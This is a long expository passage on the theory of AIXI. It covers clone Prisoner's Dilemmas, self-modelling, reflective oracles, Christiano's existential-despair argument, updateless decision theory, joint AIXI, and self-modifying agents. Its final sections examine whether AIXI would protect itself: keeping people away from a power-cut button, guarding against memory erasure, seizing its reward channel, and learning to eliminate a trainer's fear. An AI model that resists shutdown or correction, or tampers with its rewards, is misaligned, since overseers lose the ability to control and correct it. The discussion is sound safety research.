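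Wei Dai objected that game theorists did not generally accept this reasoning, which the writer Douglas Hofstadter had named superrationality, and asked why advanced minds would commonly use it. Yudkowsky answered with a definition Dai had given, in which an agent weighs each possible state of the world by the probability that it would be the actual state if the agent chose a given action. If the copy is certain to make the same move as the agent, choosing to cooperate makes mutual cooperation certain. Under Yudkowsky's general principle, which he called the Golden Law, an agent should value an action as though every sufficiently similar decision process would also choose it.

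The challenge doesn't contradict Hutter's theorem about AIXItl. The theorem compares agents in the same environment, but in the challenge AIXItl and the human each play against a copy of themselves, so they face different opponents. Defecting is the best move against an opponent that is certain to defect, so AIXItl could be making the best choice in its own environment and still earn less than the human.

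Whether AIXItl would defect is less clear. In Hutter's setup, an environment program receives the agent's move before it returns the percept, so a very short program can copy that move and return it as the opponent's. Suppose this copying program has probability 0.6, and programs in which the opponent always cooperates or always defects have 0.2 each. In a single round, the expected reward is 0.6×3 + 0.2×3 + 0.2×0 = 2.4 for cooperating and 0.6×1 + 0.2×5 + 0.2×1 = 1.8 for defecting. An agent that maximizes expected reward over these programs would therefore cooperate without knowing that its opponent was a copy.

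Repeated play wouldn't necessarily make the copying program more credible. It would never make a wrong prediction, but neither would a program that worked out the twin's moves independently, and that program would make defection the better choice. Experience can't distinguish between programs that make the same predictions, as with Dai's two ways of connecting AIXI's actions to its body. Uncomputability might help two copies of the ideal AIXI to cooperate, since no program can work out AIXI's moves independently in every situation, while the copying program only has to repeat the move it receives.

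Recognizing a copy doesn't require simulating it, either. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, including Yudkowsky, 2014) discusses CliqueBot, a program that can read its opponent's source code. CliqueBot reconstructs its own code by a standard programming trick called quining, compares the two texts without running its opponent, and cooperates if they are identical.

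When LessWrong readers rediscovered the challenge in 2011, one complained that Yudkowsky was judging minds by a cherry-picked set of games. This reader argued that for every game that makes a feature of a decision procedure look good, another makes it look useless or harmful. Someone else replied that the Prisoner's Dilemma was hardly cherry-picked, since it is the standard introduction to problems of cooperation. That is true of the ordinary game, but Yudkowsky's conclusion depends on the much more unusual case of playing against an exact copy.

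A later LessWrong post described a game that doesn't involve a copy of the agent. One player may be able to exploit its opponent, and the opponent can measure the waste heat from that player's computation. A cautious opponent might refuse to trust a machine that is doing a suspicious amount of computation. AIXItl can choose a cooperative move, but it can't choose to compute less, because Hutter's definition fixes how much it computes before each move. A much simpler program could therefore earn more in this game.

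### Rough self-models

The usual reply to the uncomputability argument was that no agent can simulate itself completely, because the simulation would have to include the agent simulating itself, and so on without end. People manage with incomplete models, and one commenter observed that babies soon learn that banging their heads hurts. An anonymous AIXI specialist also doubted that any agent could fully understand itself, but admitted having no formal version of this claim.

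Any agent inside its world faces a similar difficulty because of its size. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), an agent smaller than its environment can't store even one completely accurate hypothesis about it. Standard Bayesian reasoning, which starts with a set of possible worlds and eliminates those that conflict with the evidence, must therefore be replaced or changed, whether or not the agent is trying to understand itself.

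AIXI can't simulate itself exactly, but this reply refutes the claim that it can't have even a rough self-model. AIXI's programs can describe where its camera is, how far its arm reaches and how heavy a load its motors can lift. These facts help to predict percepts, so programs that get them right remain when wrong predictions rule out others. A commenter suggested that AIXI could also use a simplified description of its own reasoning, perhaps based on an approximation of AIXI that researchers had already programmed.

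AIXI has less reason to learn about its own choices, however. It tests its programs only on percepts, so a program that could also predict AIXI's next action would get no extra weight for doing so, unless modeling AIXI's reasoning also helped it predict AIXI's percepts. People, in contrast, often learn about their own habits by noticing what they do.

*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) defined an agent, Self-AIXI, that does learn from its own actions. Self-AIXI is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment, and it predicts the actions it will take later. It then searches only one step ahead for the best action, whereas AIXI searches through every possible plan up to the horizon.

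### Recognizing itself

AIXI could pass a simple mirror test, although Yudkowsky once joked that the "poor thing can't even recognize itself in a mirror". If it has a camera and an arm, it can learn that the arm in the mirror rises whenever it outputs the action for raising its arm. One commenter proposed giving two identical AIXI-type agents each a smiley face that lights up whenever the agent receives a reward, letting them practice in front of mirrors, and then putting them in a room together. Each might learn to interpret the other's smiley face from its experience with its own.

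AIXI could learn in this way which body its actions move, but not that a computer inside that body chooses them. A program that derives AIXI's actions from the computer can describe this correctly, but the exchange between Dai and Freeman showed that such a program can't help AIXI choose. AIXI therefore has no hypothesis that both treats its decision as the computer's output and predicts what would happen if it decided differently.

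The comparison with people doesn't answer this form of the objection. A person's model of their brain can be extremely crude and still include the idea that the brain produces their decisions. A more detailed model of AIXI's hardware wouldn't give AIXI that idea in a form it could use. A comment under *The Problem with AIXI* argued that people are not so different from AIXI, since they too underestimate dangers and believe in an afterlife. Even if so, many people also understand that a brain injury can change what they decide.

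The critics did not have a finished alternative. One LessWrong commenter pointed out that the site's own decision theories relied heavily on statements that agents make about themselves, so these theories needed an account of self-representation even more than AIXI did. The commenter could not remember much discussion of how an agent would come to represent itself.

### Believing in an uncomputable world

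A universe containing a true AIXI would be uncomputable. In 2012, Wei Dai raised the more general question of whether a reasoner that considers only computable worlds could ever come to believe in an uncomputable one. He included it in *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, a list of puzzles he had been thinking about for several years.

A standard example is a halting oracle, an imaginary box that correctly determines whether any given program will ever stop. No program can do this, so Solomonoff's method assigns zero probability to the hypothesis that a box is a halting oracle. Evidence can't raise a probability of zero, however many correct answers the box gives.

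Dai argued that allowing every hypothesis that some richer formal language can describe would not fix this, because Alfred Tarski had proved that a sufficiently strong formal language cannot define truth for its own sentences. Suppose an alien claims to have a device that recognizes the true sentences of the richer language. The language has no finite description of such a device, so the modified method still gives the alien's claim zero probability, whereas we would give it a small positive one.

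Dai's other argument used Berry's paradox, which concerns short descriptions of numbers that supposedly have none. For any probability distribution, consider the smallest whole number whose probability falls below some extremely small threshold. That phrase is a short description of the number, so Dai thought a correct version of Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, should give the number a higher probability. A commenter objected that Solomonoff's method counts only descriptions from which a program can compute the number. Dai replied that this was the difficulty, and asked how anyone could be sure that physics doesn't allow a device that finds the number.

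Some readers preferred to assume that physics is computable, or to redefine "computable" if someone discovered such a device. Another reader argued that a device that could correctly answer any question about the universe would contradict itself, because someone could ask it about its own answers. Dai answered that his device evaluated only sentences of a particular logic, so a larger theory could describe it without contradiction. He held that any formalization of induction his arguments covered would have the same kind of blind spot.

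Another question on the list was whether Solomonoff's method might still be "good enough" in practice. It comes surprisingly close when predicting a halting oracle. Suppose someone asks the box about every program of up to 30 bits, about two billion programs. The number of those that eventually stop is enough to recover every answer, because one can run all the programs in parallel until that many have stopped, and the rest never will. Writing down that number takes at most 31 bits. The guarantee described earlier therefore limits the total squared error of Solomonoff's predictions over all two billion answers to about 11, plus a constant.

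A reasoner using Solomonoff's method would thus soon rely on the box without ever believing it was an oracle. Before testing the box, though, the reasoner would be far too skeptical. It would give a probability of very roughly 2^-1,000 to the box being right about every program of up to 1,000 bits, while a person might give the alien's claim one chance in a billion. The difference would matter if the alien offered to sell the box but wouldn't let anyone try it first.

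### Agents that can contain each other

In 2015, researchers at MIRI introduced the reflective oracle, which allows an AIXI-like agent to consider worlds that contain agents as powerful as itself. The oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about the likely outputs of programs that can consult the same oracle. It can answer at random when a definite answer would cause a contradiction, as when a program asks the oracle what it will do and then does the opposite. Wyeth and Hutter explain that the resulting agent, reflective AIXI, is no harder to compute than the environments it considers, whereas the original AIXI is. In 2016, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein addressed the grain of truth problem, the problem of how agents that learn about one another can each give some probability to the others' actual behavior. They showed that a reflective oracle can be limit computable, so a program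 with access to random numbers can approximate reflective AIXI more closely the longer it runs. In 2025, Wyeth and Hutter reported that a forthcoming paper of theirs used reflective oracles to give Self-AIXI a set of possible policies that includes an optimal one. They consider reflective AIXI an excellent approach to putting an agent inside its world, but it still assumes unlimited computation, and they leave open how it would treat improvements to its own program.

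## The existential despair argument

In Dai's exchange with Freeman, programs that derive AIXI's behavior from ordinary physics had no influence on its choices, however much weight they had. Its choices depended on the remaining programs, and Dai expected the main one to connect AIXI's actions to its body. In *AIXI and Existential Despair* (2011), Paul Christiano argued instead that strange and arbitrary programs would outweigh this sensible one, and that a machine running an approximation of AIXI would come to doubt that its decisions had any effect and then behave erratically. He considered this worse than the failures LessWrong usually discussed, such as a robot that takes itself apart for spare parts.

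### The box and its two wires

Christiano imagined an agent, A, that runs an approximate version of AIXI on a physical computer. The computer sits in an indestructible box, so anvils can't damage it. One wire, W1, carries percepts into the box, and another, W2, carries A's outputs to the world. The universe follows simple laws that A can work out. Christiano assumed that specifying the signals on the two wires takes 10,000 bits beyond those needed to describe the universe.

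At first he also pretended that A could carry out Solomonoff's method perfectly. Two programs then fit everything A has seen, and both read A's percepts off W1. In Model 1, the universe follows physical law except at W2, where the program writes whatever A outputs. In Model 2, the universe follows physical law everywhere, and the program ignores A's outputs.

The two models make the same predictions because A's computer is part of the universe. If A outputs a 1, Model 1 writes a 1 on W2. Model 2 simulates the computer in the box, which calculates a 1 and puts it on W2 in the ordinary way. W2 carries the same signal in both models, so A receives the same percept. One commenter objected that the two models couldn't both be right, since Model 2 would be correct only if someone had cut W2. But W2 is intact in Model 2 and carries the simulated computer's signal to the robot's motors.

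The models differ only on actions that A doesn't take. Suppose A will output a 1, and AIXI's formula is used to predict what would happen if it output a 0 instead. Model 1 writes a 0 on the wire and works out the consequences. Model 2 discards the 0, and its simulated computer still outputs a 1. AIXI chooses actions by comparing such predictions, but A can never observe what follows from an action it didn't take.

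Model 2 is shorter because it doesn't need instructions for finding W2 and overriding the signal there. Christiano put the difference at about 10,000 bits, though he acknowledged that he had assumed this figure rather than derived it. A commenter pointed out that Model 2 still has to locate W1, and that W2 might be easy to find from there. Christiano agreed that this would shrink the difference substantially, but thought it would still be large enough.

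### Why odd models take over

Model 2 can have nearly all the weight and still not affect A's choice, because it predicts the same rewards for every action. If Models 1 and 2 were the only candidates, A would act on Model 1 and behave sensibly.

But many other programs are longer than Model 2 and shorter than Model 1. Christiano's intentionally silly example, Model 3, is the same as Model 2 except that if A ever outputs the string 0011011000111010100, its next percept includes a large reward. A has never output this string, so Model 3 also fits the data. The exception takes one conditional instruction, which is probably much shorter than instructions for finding a wire in a simulated universe.

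For example, suppose Model 3 is 5 bits longer than Model 2, and Model 1 is 10 bits longer than Model 2. A can take a useful action, which earns a reward of 1 in Model 1, or output the magic string, which earns nothing there. In Models 2 and 3, physics delivers some reward r whatever A does, and Model 3 adds a bonus of 1 for the string. The weights below are multiples of Model 1's weight.

| Program | Weight | Reward for useful action | Reward for magic string |
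| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model 2 | 1,024 | r | r |
| Model 3 | 32 | r | r + 1 |
| Model 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The useful action scores 1,056r + 1 and the magic string scores 1,056r + 32, so A outputs the string. Model 2 has about 97% of the weight but adds the same amount to both scores. Model 3 outweighs Model 1 by 32 to 1, so A would choose the useful action only if it were worth more than 32 times the bonus.

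The imbalance is far greater with Christiano's figure. If the exception for the 19-digit string takes 50 bits, Model 3 outweighs Model 1 by 2^9,950 to 1.

When the string brings no bonus, A rules out Model 3 and moves on to Model 4, which has a different string. There are 524,288 strings of 19 bits alone, and even models with strings thousands of bits long are shorter than Model 1, so A would never finish testing them. Christiano didn't expect A to do exactly this, because other odd programs would affect its behavior in more complicated ways, but he expected the result to be just as arbitrary.

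If A somehow accepted Model 1, it would face the anvil problem again. Model 1 contains the same kind of injection code as Dai's program, so A would see no need to protect its processor. Uncertainty between Models 1 and 2 wouldn't help either, since only Model 1 would affect A's choices.

### How a bounded agent might escape

A real machine can't carry out Solomonoff's method perfectly, and Christiano considered whether this limitation might let it avoid the problem. A is inside the universe, so it can't simulate the whole universe to confirm that Model 2 gets all its outputs right. Model 1 is easier to check, because A only has to compare the outputs in its memory with the signals it observes on W2.

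Suppose A treats each output it can't check as a coin flip that Model 2 might have got wrong. Each one then halves Model 2's probability, so even an advantage of 10,000 bits disappears after 10,000 unchecked outputs. A would end up trusting Model 1 because it didn't understand how its own program worked.

Christiano thought an AI's good behavior was fragile if it depended on the AI failing to realize something, and he argued that A would probably accept Model 2 anyway. A competent reasoner would give some fixed probability to Model 2 being right about all the unchecked outputs, rather than treating each one as a separate coin flip. If that probability is 1%, Model 2 loses about 7 bits once, however many outputs remain unchecked. Christiano answered the objection that A couldn't model itself with the usual reply that people can't simulate themselves either.

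A might also be able to observe its own hardware, such as the transistor that sets the voltage on W2. Model 1 overrides only the wire, so it must use ordinary physics to predict the transistor's state, as Model 2 does. If that physics predicts the transistor's state correctly, it also predicts the wire's voltage correctly, and the override explains nothing more. Christiano acknowledged that a program with a subtler override might do better.

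The last reason was that A's reasoning software might, simply to save computation, take into account that an algorithm produces A's outputs. A would then give some probability to Models 1 and 2 being equivalent and eventually settle on the shorter one.

Another commenter thought the endless regress of self-simulation would protect A, because no computable approximation of AIXI could finish running Model 2. This argument works for an agent that has to run a program before giving it any weight, but not for the kind Christiano had in mind, which can reason about a program without running it.

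### Whether the odd models cancel

For every program that rewards the magic string, another punishes it. A commenter called these Models 3.1 and 3.2 and argued that they should be equally complex, so their effects should cancel and only Model 1 would affect the decision. Christiano had anticipated this objection in his post, where he compared the situation to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of heaven makes belief in God worthwhile. Critics of the wager reply that another god might reward disbelief. Christiano granted that all the strange models might cancel in the same way, but thought this "outlandishly unlikely".

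The arithmetic supports Christiano here, because the cancellation has to be almost exact. In the small example, Model 3.1 has weight 32. If Model 3.2 has the same weight, they cancel and A takes the useful action. If Model 3.2 is one bit longer, its weight is 16, which leaves the string with a net advantage of 16, compared with 1 for Model 1. The two weights must match to within about 3% for Model 1 to determine the action. If Model 3 outweighs Model 1 by 2^9,950 to 1, the weights of Models 3.1 and 3.2 must match to within one part in 2^9,950.

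The Solomonoff prior doesn't guarantee such pairs. The lengths of "add" and "subtract" instructions depend on the universal computer, and limits on rewards can also break the symmetry. If rewards can't fall below 0 and A is already getting 0, a bonus is possible but a penalty isn't.

Odd hypotheses don't cancel on some specially chosen universal computers, such as those in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. On such a computer, a short program can describe a world that gives normal rewards as long as AIXI follows some useless routine, but never gives another reward if AIXI departs from it. AIXI then follows the routine and never discovers that rewards would have continued without it.

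Wyeth defended the cancellation reply in *Responses to all criticisms of AIXI* (2025), arguing that an agent unsure whether its actions matter should normally act as if they do. That deals with Model 2, which Christiano had already said would drop out, but not with Model 3, in which one of A's possible outputs matters a great deal. Another commenter suggested excluding programs that ignore A's outputs, but Model 3 responds to those outputs, so it would remain.

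### Actions as a free input

Wyeth mainly objected that AIXI doesn't have to explain its own actions, since its programs receive them as input. If AIXI sees its arm make the movement it chose, a program can copy the choice from the input. Wyeth considered this strictly simpler than any physical explanation of where the choice came from.

A commenter on Christiano's post gave an example in which this is clearly right. In it, W2 leads to a repeater station that sends each output straight back to A. "Return the last action" is a very short program, while a program that ignores A's actions has to simulate A or list the same bits one by one, so it is much longer if A's outputs are complicated.

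In Christiano's universe, the actions still add nothing to the program's length, but the instructions for where to put them do. Which model is shorter depends on what the program simulates. If it simulates only a room, a camera and an arm, nothing in it computes A's choices, and the shortest way to get them is to read the input. If it simulates a complete universe containing A's computer, the simulation already produces the choices, and overriding them makes the program longer.

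Christiano thought that a rough knowledge of physics would be enough, since people accept a view like Model 2 without a complete theory of physics. But a program that only approximates physics can lose its advantage over Model 1. Suppose a version of Model 2 predicts each binary output with 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time, and that every output affects what A sees next. The program then loses about 0.47 bits per output on average, while Model 1 loses none because it reads the outputs directly. A 10,000-bit advantage is gone after about 21,000 outputs, and odd models built on the same rough physics lose theirs too. The argument therefore requires either an exact simulation of A or a reasoner that can trust an exact physical model without running it.

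One commenter wondered whether the free outputs could also supply some of the information that Model 2 needs about the universe's starting conditions. If so, the resulting program would be shorter than Model 2 and would still respond to A's actions. Christiano doubted that it would be shorter, because A's first outputs contain only information from its first inputs, and the program would have to explain those inputs before it could use the outputs.

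Another reader expected A's picture of the world to include an object that was in fact A, even if A never thought "that is me". Christiano's argument is consistent with this, since Model 2 contains A's computer, but AIXI can't use that kind of self-model to guide its choices.

### Updateless decision theory

LessWrong's decision theorists wanted to fix this problem by letting an agent reason about what would follow if its own program gave a different output. Wei Dai had proposed such a procedure in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), and it became known as updateless decision theory (UDT).

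Dai's agent knows its own source code, S, and has to choose an output for an input X, made up of its memories and sensory data. For each possible output Y, it considers what would follow if S returned Y on input X. Any program that runs S on X, or runs a different but logically equivalent procedure, would then receive Y. *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010) sums up this idea in the phrase "You're all your copies at once." The agent treats the physical universe as a program with S somewhere inside it, and picks the output that makes the universe run in the way the agent most prefers.

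For such an agent, Model 2 no longer drops out. The agent finds its own computation inside the simulated box and works out what would happen on W2 if that computation returned something else. Suppose the useful action earns a reward of 1 in the real world and the magic string earns 0. With the weights used earlier, the useful action scores 1,024×1 + 32×1 = 1,056 across Models 2 and 3, while the string scores only 32, from the bonus in Model 3. The agent therefore chooses the useful action without needing Model 1. It could also see that smashing its processor would stop S from running, and that both players in Yudkowsky's clone challenge run S.

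*Towards a New Decision Theory* also covers an agent whose choice affects a prediction about it. A predictor flips a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that starts with $100 ends up with $5,050 on average if its program pays on heads, and with $100 if it refuses. Dai's agent therefore pays even after seeing heads. The theory is called updateless because the agent still counts the tails case after seeing heads, since its output on heads also influences the prediction on tails.

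Dai named two major open problems. The first was how the agent should judge the way a prediction depends on S's output, since the predictor might not run S itself. Dai assigned this judgment to a "mathematical intuition subroutine" and left open how it would work. S has only one correct output for a given input, so considering any other output means reasoning about what would follow from a mathematical falsehood. The second problem was how to translate preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs. He also called the rule of maximizing expected utility under mathematical uncertainty a temporary placeholder.

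Wyeth argues in *Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents* that there is still no satisfactory theory of mathematical uncertainty, or uncertainty about the results of computations. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) adds that the best current proposals for UDT take exponential time. *A way of specifying utility functions for UDT* (2011), a post partly inspired by Christiano, predicted that a UDT agent probably wouldn't sabotage its own processor or become "solipsistic". That was a reasonable expectation, but about a procedure that nobody had fully specified.

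A commenter on Christiano's post noticed that AIXI's hypothesis class contains programs that reason like UDT. Such a program takes a proposed action, assumes that A's algorithm outputs it, and predicts the resulting percept. An AIXI that relied on this program would act like a UDT agent, and the program would keep making correct predictions. The commenter suggested training AIXI to do this by rewarding the choices a UDT agent would make. Christiano replied that training might produce the right behavior but didn't seem able to make A assign the program high probability. Other programs could predict the same rewards equally well.

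### Predicting actions and percepts together

Fourteen years after Christiano's post, Wyeth and Hutter studied joint AIXI, the variant mentioned earlier whose programs have to predict its actions as well as its percepts. If M is the total weight of the programs that produce a given sequence, joint AIXI predicts its next percept like this:

```
P(percept | history, action) = M(history, action, percept) / M(history, action)
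```

Because of the denominator, programs that assigned the action a high probability gain weight when the agent considers taking it, so the action becomes evidence about which world the agent is in. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds. In one, the reward is always 1 and the agent pulls the right lever 90% of the time. In the other, the reward is always 0 and the agent pulls the left lever 90% of the time. AIXI calculates an expected reward of 0.5 for either lever. Joint AIXI calculates 0.9 for the right lever and 0.1 for the left, so it pulls the right one, even though its choice doesn't affect the reward in either world. This is a form of evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what taking it would indicate.

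Physics-only programs can therefore influence joint AIXI. If Model 2 includes some randomness and gives each of A's possible outputs a nonzero probability, it predicts the physical consequences of each. But if Model 2 assigns probability 1 to A outputting a 1, conditioning on a 0 rules out Model 2. The value of outputting a 0 could then depend on odd programs in which something unexpected has happened. In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth raised a similar question about an agent that reads its own source code and becomes nearly certain of its decisions. The calculation never divides by zero, but Wyeth left open how the agent would behave.

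Joint AIXI may fail to learn an environment that merely copies its actions. This follows from *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, a 2011 paper on Solomonoff's method by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane. In the version of this environment that Wyeth and Hutter used, each percept is a reward of 0 or 1, equal to the last action. For some sequences of actions, joint AIXI gives the whole run of correct percepts a probability that falls toward zero. AIXI's own mixture can't fail this way. If the copying program is 10 bits long, AIXI always gives the correct run a probability of at least 1/1,024.

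An agent that always chose 1, the best action here, would never produce a harmful sequence, because the harmful sequences are uncomputable. Wyeth and Hutter considered the worst case because joint AIXI isn't among its own hypotheses and they had no useful guarantee about how it would act.

Their positive result is that rescaling lets joint AIXI learn deterministic environments. They doubt that this extends to environments with chance, but the question is open. Another version, which turns each program into an environment before averaging, always gives the percepts at least a fixed fraction of the probability that AIXI's mixture gives them, so it avoids the copying failure even without rescaling.

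These theorems support Christiano's general suspicion that Solomonoff's method doesn't transfer easily to an agent that is part of its world, but not his particular prediction. Joint AIXI fails in the copying environment because of the sequence of actions, not because it has concluded that its choices don't matter, and the rescaled version learns the rule. But the positive result doesn't refute Christiano, because it concerns only the percepts that follow the actions the agent takes. Models 1, 2 and 3 can all predict the same percepts for those actions but different ones for every alternative action, and neither result shows which of these programs would guide A's choice.

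Later work has mostly moved away from joint AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that joint AIXI's interaction with an environment may fall outside the class of hypotheses it can learn, and uses reflective oracles to build a class that avoids this problem. Wyeth also adopted reflective oracles but found that an agent that predicts its own actions may not trust itself to carry out a plan. For example, it might refuse to swim to a better island because it could choose to sink once in the water. Wyeth tried to prove that an agent with enough confidence in its own future choices would act almost optimally, but later marked the theorem as broken.

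## Would AIXI protect its power supply, code and memory?

In December 2011, Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued on LessWrong that AIXI could learn to protect itself without locating itself in the world, just by noticing that certain events near its machine are followed by bad changes in its percepts. Armstrong had worked on the question with Daniel Dewey and Owain Evans. He concluded that with practice AIXI would protect its power supply and guard against harmful false memories, but would do nothing to stop anyone from reversing its goal or wiping its memory.

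### Four buttons

Armstrong's agent tries to maximize the number of "Grues", an invented object, added up over time. A Grue appears if the first bit of the agent's output is 1, and one disappears if the bit is 0. The agent observes the time and the number of Grues, and it has run long enough to learn all this. Armstrong then added a button and varied what the button did.

Suppose the button cuts the power for one step. The agent doesn't experience being off, but it sees the clock jump from n to n+2, and it may find fewer Grues because unattended Grues decay or get stolen. These percepts fit a simple program in which the world skips a step and Grues go missing when someone presses the button. An agent that relies on this program will keep people away from the button. It could learn from power surges and hard knocks to protect other parts of its machine in the same way.

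AIXI can only learn the effects of losing power from outages that end, but it can extrapolate to a permanent one. If a program resumes the percepts only when the power returns, it produces none after a permanent outage. AIXI counts that as a loss if its rewards are positive.

A button that reverses the agent's goal is harder to detect. While the button is down, the agent outputs 0 where it would have output 1, and Grues disappear. The agent's record shows that every 0 destroyed a Grue and every 1 created one, as the agent expected. The record doesn't include what the agent was trying to achieve, so the button seems to have done nothing.

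One commenter thought an effective agent would at least notice that the number of Grues fell whenever the button was down. Armstrong replied that the agent's own output of the bit that destroys Grues already fully explained the fall. Another commenter suggested that the agent might come to believe in an entity that makes or destroys Grues depending on a switch, and would then guard the switch. But a program gains no weight by predicting AIXI's actions, and AIXI plans as if it will keep choosing the best action whatever the switch's position.

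Armstrong's conclusion that the button seems to have no effect is slightly too strong. The agent always outputs 0 while the button is down, so its record can't rule out a program in which a 1 would also have destroyed a Grue, or one in which a 1 would have created five. These programs are longer than the one that ignores the button, but pressing and not pressing have equal value under the simpler program, so the longer ones could determine which AIXI prefers. AIXI might then guard the button or press it, without a good reason for either.

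If the button erases the agent's memory, the agent can't learn from experience that this is bad, because it forgets the experience. Hutter's formula also assumes that every later choice will draw on everything AIXI has seen by then. In the earlier example with two levers, AIXI values pulling Right first at 12 because it expects to use what it learns. If someone resets AIXI to its starting state between the pulls, it will pull Right again whatever happened the first time, and the plan is worth only 8, less than the 10 for pulling Left twice. Armstrong conceded that AIXI might guard against erasure indirectly, if attempts to erase its memory sometimes left harmful false memories instead.

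The last button alters a memory. The agent remembers not making a Grue at some step, yet there is an extra one at the next. It assumes its memory is accurate, so it concludes that the world has changed in a very odd way. If it likes the change, it will try to make such changes happen more often. Otherwise it will look for the cause and try to stop it.

### What the commenters disputed

Yudkowsky objected that AIXI can't want Grues. It maximizes a reward signal, and Grues matter to it only as hidden variables in a program that outputs numbers. Someone could make the reward depend on the number of Grues, but AIXI would then take over the reward channel if it could. Yudkowsky also said he couldn't check Armstrong's reasoning, because Armstrong hadn't explained what happened to the sequences of numbers that AIXI predicts.

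Most of the reasoning still applies if each cycle's reward depends on the number of Grues. No cycles pass while AIXI is off, so the lost time doesn't itself reduce its rewards, but having fewer Grues when it is turned back on does. The arguments about a reversed goal and an erased memory don't depend on what the rewards measure. A forged memory of a past reward has no direct value, because the formula counts only present and future rewards, but it can still mislead AIXI about which future events will bring rewards.

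Christiano doubted that AIXI would notice an altered memory. If someone removed a Grue from its record, AIXI would just consider worlds in which that Grue never existed. Armstrong answered that he meant imperfect alterations. For example, the record might count the Grues as 1, 2, 3, 3, 5, 6 while other evidence suggested that the second 3 should be a 4. If AIXI knew of no way to make two Grues at once, it could look for what such odd moments had in common.

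Christiano's other objection concerned timing. Suppose that at step 100 someone alters AIXI's memory of step 10. AIXI would think that something odd happened at step 10, but it couldn't attribute this to an event at step 100. In Wyeth and Hutter's formal definition, an environment program may read actions only up to step t before it produces the percept for step t. Whether anyone alters the memory at step 100 can depend on what AIXI does after step 10, so in such a program the alteration can't affect the percept at step 10. A program that fixes all of history in advance, including AIXI's own actions, would avoid this restriction, but Christiano thought that AIXI would stop caring about its decisions if it believed such a program.

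Armstrong proposed that the oddity at step 10 and the button press at step 100 might have a common cause, a plan that people form at step 10. If AIXI could predict people well enough, it would try to prevent such plans, or encourage them if they would increase its reward. It might also learn that nothing odd happens during long periods without people.

A program can express this common cause without reaching back in time, but it gives AIXI little protection once a plan exists. The record of step 10 looks normal until step 100, so at step 50 an AIXI that relied on this program would infer that nobody had planned anything and would have no reason to stop the person about to press the button.

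### Raising an AIXI

Another commenter suggested raising AIXI in a safe environment where a teacher could show it how to protect itself, just as people have to be taught not to play in traffic. Readers heavily downvoted the comment. Wyeth later defended it, arguing that an approximation of AIXI in a robot body could receive pain signals as lower rewards, and engineers could repair it after minor accidents. Wyeth argued that it would learn to avoid pain long before it understood what pain meant.

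In a later discussion, a reader pointed out that some people who can't feel pain do things much like dropping an anvil on their heads, such as jumping off roofs to impress their friends or walking on injured feet until they need an amputation. This weakens the argument that AIXI would stay safe because people do, since people may rely on pain more than on an accurate picture of their bodies. It also supports giving AIXI something like pain.

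Armstrong developed the idea of training in 2014, in *Can AIXI be trained to do anything a human can?* A person would control the reward channel and lower the reward whenever something dangerous came near AIXI's machine. The trainer could also reward AIXI for leaving a repair robot intact or building more of them. If AIXI had a button that cut its calculations short, the trainer could use rewards to teach it to press the button in games that penalize too much computation. AIXI would then act as if it valued its own survival, without having any concept of itself. Armstrong conceded that the trainer might need to be impossibly intelligent, but he thought the possibility made flat statements about what AIXI would never do look wrong.

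One reader objected that AIXI might learn the wrong rule. Rewards would fall when the trainer noticed a danger, so "a human sensing danger is bad" would predict the rewards better than the danger itself would. AIXI might then remove the trainer's fear and experiment with nuclear weapons. This is a serious problem for Armstrong's proposal, because more training of the same kind would only confirm the wrong rule.

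Another reader described training as an indirect way to choose a prior. If training gives AIXI an initial history s₀, it afterward assigns a continuation s the probability

```
P′(s) = P(s₀ followed by s | s₀)
```

One reader thought designers should choose a prior and build it in directly, even if the result no longer worked like AIXI. That avoids a long training period, but someone still has to work out which prior would make an agent protect its processor.

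### Putting the code inside the world

Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring built the agent's code into the formal model in *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents* (2011). Their agent resembles AIXI but can rewrite its own program, which the environment can read but not change. A companion paper, Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), also lets the environment change the program. In each cycle, the agent outputs an action and a proposed next program, and the environment returns an observation and the program that will actually run next. An imaginary, infinitely fast computer outside the environment runs this program.

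The agent's way of evaluating the future differs from AIXI's in one place. If h is the history so far, and we leave out the weights for different times, the two rules are:

```
AIXI:              value(h) = utility(h) + max(a) value(h, a)
Modifiable agent:  value(h) = utility(h) + value(h, c(h))
```

AIXI assumes it will take the best available action next, whereas the modifiable agent works out which action program c will choose. If the modifiable agent knows what the button does, it can therefore predict that it will destroy Grues after someone reverses its goal.

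The mortality paper is named after one of its results, that an agent able to rewrite its code can turn itself into something that no longer pursues its goal. Orseau and Ring treated this as a kind of death. They tested agents with the offer described in LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit*, which a utility maximizer accepts. The agent can get more reward than it could in any other way, but only by making itself unable to do anything except some default action.

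Suppose that an agent has 10 cycles left and expects 0.5 per cycle, for a total of 5. If it becomes a simpleton, it will get 1 per cycle, for a total of 10. It is right to accept by its own standard. But if it would get nothing when the offer turned out to be false, it should accept only if it is more than 50% sure that the offer is genuine. Taking its own code into account therefore doesn't make an agent preserve its intelligence at any price. (When Ring and Orseau also let a reward maximizer fake its own inputs, it behaved like an agent that wanted only to survive.)

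In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) modelled each action as having two parts, something the agent does to the world and the name of the policy that will choose its next action. They called an agent ignorant if it evaluates its plans as if its present policy will keep making the choices, and proved that such an agent is indifferent between plans that differ only in how it modifies itself. It could therefore wreck its own decision-making by accident, like a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer.

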